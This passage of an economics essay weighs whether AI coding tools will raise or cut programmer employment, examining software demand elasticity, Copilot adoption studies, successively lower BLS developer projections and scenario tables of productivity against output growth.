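Crane and Soto's method removes much of the demand response that elasticity measures. Suppose a software company has 50 programmers and 50 other employees, and AI lets 40 programmers do the work of 50. If sales stay flat, the company needs 40 programmers and 50 others. If sales rise by half, it needs 60 programmers and 75 others. Measured against the growth in other employees, programmer employment falls 20 percent short in both cases, although the company loses ten programmers in the first and gains ten in the second.

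A study that compares individual firms can similarly miss growth in total demand for software. If Copilot makes software cheaper and customers everywhere order more of it, firms with early and late reviews both benefit, so the comparison doesn't capture the gain. New companies that serve this demand aren't in the sample. The comparison can also overstate the gain, because it counts work that early adopters win from their rivals. The same limits apply to Chen and Stratton's employment estimates.

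Only about a quarter of the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study are in information technology, and many of the others, such as banks, build software for their own use. When software becomes cheaper to build, these firms save directly, without waiting for a seller to cut its price. If they had wanted much more software at the lower cost, they would have had reason to hire more technical workers, but hiring fell. This suggests that in-house demand was inelastic in the first year, but the evidence is weak because firms may need more than a year to plan new projects.

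Managers may also have reduced hiring before AI saved them much labor. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had done so because of AI they were already using. If expectations caused part of the fall in hiring, that part is weak evidence of how customers respond to cheaper software, because the labor savings hadn't yet happened.

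Each of the main results therefore fits either kind of demand. In the table, "elastic" means above the break-even elasticity.

| Result | If demand is elastic | If demand is inelastic |
|---|---|---|
| US developer employment has grown since 2022 | Cheaper software probably added to the growth, and better tools should add more jobs | Other growth in demand hid the losses from AI, and employment will fall if that growth stops |
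| Coder growth has slowed by about 3 points a year relative to other workers in the same industries | Each product needs fewer coders, but higher sales can more than make up for it | Each product needs fewer coders, and sales grow too little to make up for it |
| Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired 29% fewer technical workers | Hiring should recover and then exceed its old level as firms start more projects | Hiring stays low until the staff has shrunk, then settles at the level needed to replace people who leave |
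| Young workers in AI-exposed jobs are 19% behind their peers | Experienced workers gain from new demand, and beginners gain too if some of their tasks still need people | Beginners lose jobs first because firms can easily stop hiring them, and losses later spread to older workers |

The early years may also be a poor guide to later ones. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, and the Copilot they studied mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. Autonomous agents could also replace engineers with more experience. But Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to increase in the long run, once businesses have had time to adapt and develop new products.

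The fall in junior hiring could change AI's effect on programmer employment, because today's beginners will become the experienced engineers of the 2030s. If firms train too few of them and demand for software then grows strongly, employers will compete for scarce engineers, and pay will rise more than employment.

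## How forecasts treat the unknown elasticity

Anyone who forecasts programmer employment has to assume something about demand for software, even without putting a number on it. The best-known American projections come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which each year projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead. Job seekers, colleges and state governments use them to decide which careers are worth training for. In August 2026, the BLS projected that the number of software developers would grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035.

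### From population to programmers

BLS explains its method in a handbook chapter, *Employment Projections*. It first projects the labor force, then the growth of the whole economy, then what consumers, businesses, governments and foreigners will buy. It uses these purchases to work out how much each industry must produce and how many people the industry needs. Finally, it divides each industry's jobs among occupations.

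For consumer goods, the bureau estimates how spending has responded to incomes, prices and habit, so each category has an elasticity of some kind. Software that firms buy or build instead counts as investment in intellectual property. The bureau takes the total for that investment from a US economic model licensed from S&P Global. Prices may matter inside that model, but the handbook gives no elasticity for software.

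The bureau then estimates jobs from output, using the past relationship between an industry's hours of work, its output, its wages relative to its prices, and time. The time trend stands in for technological change.

Only 10 percent of developers work for software publishers, while 29 percent work in computer systems design and 11 percent in finance and insurance. The number of developers at banks therefore depends on demand for banking and on developers' share of bank jobs. For example, if banks needed a million workers in 2035 and developers kept today's share of, say, 5 percent, banks would employ 50,000 developers. If the bureau's economists expected banks to want more software, they might raise the share to 5.5 percent, which would add 5,000 jobs. They base such changes on past data, articles and interviews with experts. The new share reflects a single judgment about the combined effect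 of lower prices, demand shifts and productivity.

BLS published the reasons behind these judgments for its 2024–34 edition. It projects that developers' share of jobs will rise because of two shifts in demand: more devices contain software and connect to the internet, and research on AI, robotics and electric vehicles requires new programs. It projects that computer programmers' share will fall, partly because automation makes them more efficient. BLS lists no productivity effect for developers, although they use the same AI tools.

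### Three editions, each lower than the last

| Edition | Developers at the start | Developers ten years later | Jobs added | Growth | Growth, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | 303,700 | 17.9% | 4.0% |
| 2024–34 | 1,693,800 | 1,961,400 | 267,700 | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | 174,700 | 10.2% | 3.5% |

The bureau rounds the latest growth figure to 10 percent, but its job numbers work out to 10.2 percent, the figure given in WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which reprints the official data. The decline may go back further, since BHEF's *What Occupational Trends and Jobs Are Expected to See the Most Growth* mentions a projected 26 percent increase by 2032, which probably comes from the edition before these three.

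The latest cut is the largest in the table. In July 2026, BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) still projected 267,700 new developer jobs and strong growth in computer occupations, fueled by AI adoption. Six weeks later, the new edition cut that job projection by 35 percent. It projects about 103,000 fewer developers in 2035 than the 2023–33 edition projected for 2033. A weaker economy can't be the reason, because projected growth for all occupations rose.

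The bureau's stated reasons for growth have hardly changed: more software for AI, robotics and connected devices, more spending on security, and more products that contain software. They don't explain why the bureau now expects slower growth than it did a year earlier. AI may be part of the reason. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* reports that most of the changes BLS made after studying AI were in a few groups, including computer occupations, but does not specify what BLS changed for developers. Slow recent growth may also have lowered the projection, since the starting number of developers rose by only 1.5 percent between the first edition and the third.

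### A price effect without a number

In the bureau's *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) write that AI may lower prices and so raise demand for software and the people who develop it. They accept that productivity gains could outweigh the added demand, but see "no clear evidence to support this conjecture." They give no elasticity, and there is no clearer evidence that demand will outweigh productivity.

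Exposure scores can't replace an estimate of the elasticity, because they contain no information about demand. BLS used them to choose which occupations to study, according to its slides. In August 2026, it released its own four exposure categories, which combine five outside sources.

The projections also assume that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past. In a technical note to BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau says that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. Adding a general rise in productivity to the model would not change any employment figure, because the model assumes full employment and every industry would produce more with the same number of workers. To show AI's effect on developers, the bureau would need to know how much more productivity rises in some industries than in others, and it has no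 data on this. It says its results describe what would happen under its assumptions and are not a forecast.

There is a case for such caution. In the 2010s many people expected self-driving trucks to replace drivers, but the bureau made no adjustment for them, and the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. The bureau was too cautious, however, about people who processed photographs. It saw that digital cameras would eliminate jobs and projected a 23.6 percent decline from 2004 to 2014, but employment fell by 67 percent.

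The latest projection of 10 percent more developers in ten years amounts to growth of about 1 percent a year. Bessen's data can be used to estimate how fast software output would have to grow to match it. If output per developer grows by 3.9 percent a year, as it did from 2003 to 2022, software output has to grow by 4.9 percent a year. If productivity keeps growing at the recent 6.0 percent, output has to grow by 7.0 percent. Both rates are below the 9.3 percent a year that Bessen found for the past two decades. The comparison is rough because Bessen counts developers from a different survey, but it suggests that the official projection is based on fairly pessimistic assumptions about demand, or else on faster productivity growth than it states.

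### What the rival forecasts need

Some forecasts are far gloomier. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Bessen cites a blog post by Matt Shumer that rattled financial markets and described AI as becoming "a general substitute for cognitive work." Neither prediction is specifically about programmers, but we can work out what would have to happen for them to lose jobs on a similar scale.

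For half of programming jobs to disappear in five years, productivity would only have to double if people bought no more software than today. If output kept growing by 9.3 percent a year, it would be 1.56 times as high after five years, and productivity would have to rise 3.1-fold. Productivity would have to rise even more if faster price cuts brought in extra customers. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a demand shift as strong as that elasticity implies for 2003–2025, it would have to rise eightfold.

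In the simplest case, if the elasticity is one or more, no productivity gain would be large enough to reduce programmer employment. But a pessimist can predict job losses without assuming inelastic demand, by arguing that the simplest case doesn't apply. Sellers may keep the savings, buyers may respond too slowly, or AI may do nearly all the work while other costs keep software from getting much cheaper.

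Bessen's more hopeful forecast also depends on how quickly AI raises productivity, and Bessen does not say how long the 50 percent improvement would take. If output grows by 9.3 percent a year and productivity by 6.0 percent, the number of developers grows by 17 percent in five years. At the same output growth, if productivity rises by 50 percent in total over the five years, employment grows by only 4 percent. If AI's 50 percent comes on top of the 3.9 percent a year that developers were already gaining from other tools, employment falls by 14 percent. Output would have to grow by almost 13 percent a year to prevent that fall. Elastic demand could speed up output growth that much, but the fast growth of early 2026 is too recent to show a lasting acceleration.

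Demand can also shift downward. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to replace software engineers, but they acknowledge in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI sometimes sharply reduces demand for a company's product. The company's programmers can then lose their jobs even if AI can't do their work.

### Five years of faster productivity

The next table compares productivity gains of different sizes. The third column holds output growth at 9.3 percent a year, so it leaves out any extra sales from faster price cuts. The last two columns include those sales. They use the simplest case and add the yearly demand shift that would fit the 2003–2025 figures, which is 7.1 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.8 percent at 1.5.

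| Productivity after five years (today = 1) | Yearly output growth that keeps employment steady | Employment if output grows 9.3% a year | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 (average pace of 2003–2025) | 4.3% | +27% | +27% | +27% |
| 1.5 | 8.4% | +4% | +15% | +40% |
| 2 | 15% | −22% | 0% | +62% |
| 5 | 38% | −69% | −37% | +156% |
| 10 | 58% | −84% | −55% | +263% |

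All three employment columns agree in the first row because they describe the same past. They diverge as productivity grows faster than before.

If output growth stays at 9.3 percent, any productivity gain above 56 percent reduces employment. Demirer and colleagues measured a 30 percent gain in releases, which is well below that threshold, and a 180 percent gain in commits, which would be far above it if all of those commits became finished software.

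With a fivefold productivity gain, output would have to grow by 38 percent a year to keep everyone employed. During the boom of the late 1990s, it grew by 21 percent a year, the fastest of the periods compared earlier. Five years of growth at that pace would offset only a 2.6-fold productivity gain. The scenario in the bottom right corner of the table is even harder to believe, because output would have to more than double every year.

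In the column for an elasticity of 0.5, demand is inelastic, but employment still holds steady if productivity doubles because the demand shift makes up for the jobs that AI removes. This assumes five more years of growth like that of the smartphone era. Without the shift, the same doubling would cut employment by 29 percent.

### Jobs can fall before they recover

Because buyers need time to respond to lower prices, demand is usually less elastic in the short run than in the long run. The size of a temporary job loss depends on how quickly productivity rises compared with how quickly buyers adjust.

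Suppose the long-run elasticity is 1.5, but buyers make only a fifth of the remaining adjustment each year (measured in logarithms). If productivity doubles all at once and nothing else changes, employment develops as follows.

| Years after the gain | Elasticity so far | Employment compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −38% |
| 3 | 0.73 | −17% |
| 5 | 1.01 | +1% |
| 10 | 1.34 | +26% |
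| Eventually | 1.50 | +41% |

An economist who measured the elasticity after one year would conclude that demand is very inelastic and that most of the lost jobs will never return, even though employment in the industry would recover within ten years.

The loss is much smaller if productivity doubles gradually over ten years. Employment then bottoms out about 10 percent below its starting level in the fourth and fifth years, and has almost recovered by the tenth. If demand also grew by 3 percent a year for other reasons, the decline would barely be visible. Earlier programming tools spread slowly enough for this to happen, so the steady job growth of past decades is weak evidence of how the industry would cope with a sudden gain.

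In practice, firms would not fire 38 percent of their programmers if they expected to need them again soon. Hiring and training are expensive, so some firms would keep spare staff, and part of the adjustment would come through lower pay. As in the recent hiring slowdown, people looking for their first job would probably be hurt most.

The official projections would not show such a slump, because BLS publishes no figures for the years between the start and end of the decade and assumes full employment at the end. A projection of 10 percent growth by 2035 is consistent with either steady hiring or a deep fall until 2030 followed by a strong recovery.

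### How economists could measure the response

According to a review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), one of the unknowns about AI and work is which jobs will have growing demand. Better data could reduce the uncertainty. The Argument reports that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. Imas wants price data from across the economy so that economists can estimate elasticities.

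Such data would show where AI is making software cheaper and how much of the saving reaches buyers. Economists could compare simple business websites, where AI may cut costs a lot, with flight-control software, where safety rules probably keep costs high. If website sales grew faster as their relative price fell, the difference in growth would give a rough elasticity, though demand for websites might be growing faster for other reasons. Price data also leave out in-house software, which Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, call own-account software.

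Contract records would help with business software, because list prices often differ from what customers pay. The records could show each customer's price, number of users and renewal decision. Customers usually agree on renewal dates years in advance, so economists could compare those who renewed just before a price cut with those who renewed just after it, much as Raymond and Dillon used the dates of GitHub contract reviews. One seller's records can't show whether a new customer used to pay a rival. For that, researchers would need each buyer's spending on all software, including the wages of its own programmers.

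Experiments can rule out demand shifts. Suppose a seller randomly offers half of 2,000 small firms a program for $100 and the other half the same program for $80. If 100 firms buy at the higher price and 130 at the lower one, the elasticity is about 1.2. But if 20 of the 30 extra customers would otherwise have bought a competing program, only 10 are new to this kind of software. The experiment also leaves competitors' prices unchanged, whereas AI could lower them all.

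A voucher experiment could better estimate the elasticity of total demand for software. A government agency could give randomly chosen firms a discount on any software, whether they buy it, commission it or pay their own staff to write it. Comparing these firms' total use of software with that of other firms would largely avoid mistaking a switch between products for new demand. Demand might still look too elastic because firms rushed to buy before the voucher expired, or too inelastic because they had too little time to reorganize their work around new software. The experiment would also miss companies that don't exist yet but would start up if software were cheaper.

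Researchers could study the choice between building and buying software by giving AI coding agents to randomly chosen companies and recording what each company then builds, buys and cancels, and which postponed projects it starts. This would show whether tools built in-house add to the total amount of software or replace commercial products, and whether programmers or other employees build them. The experiment would not measure how far software sellers would cut their prices once all their customers could build their own tools.

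An experiment can't measure a ten-year response in less than ten years, but it can test prices the market hasn't reached yet. The agency could give some firms a 25 percent discount and others 90 percent. If the elasticity were clearly lower for the larger discount, demand would be approaching satiation at prices AI could bring within a few years.
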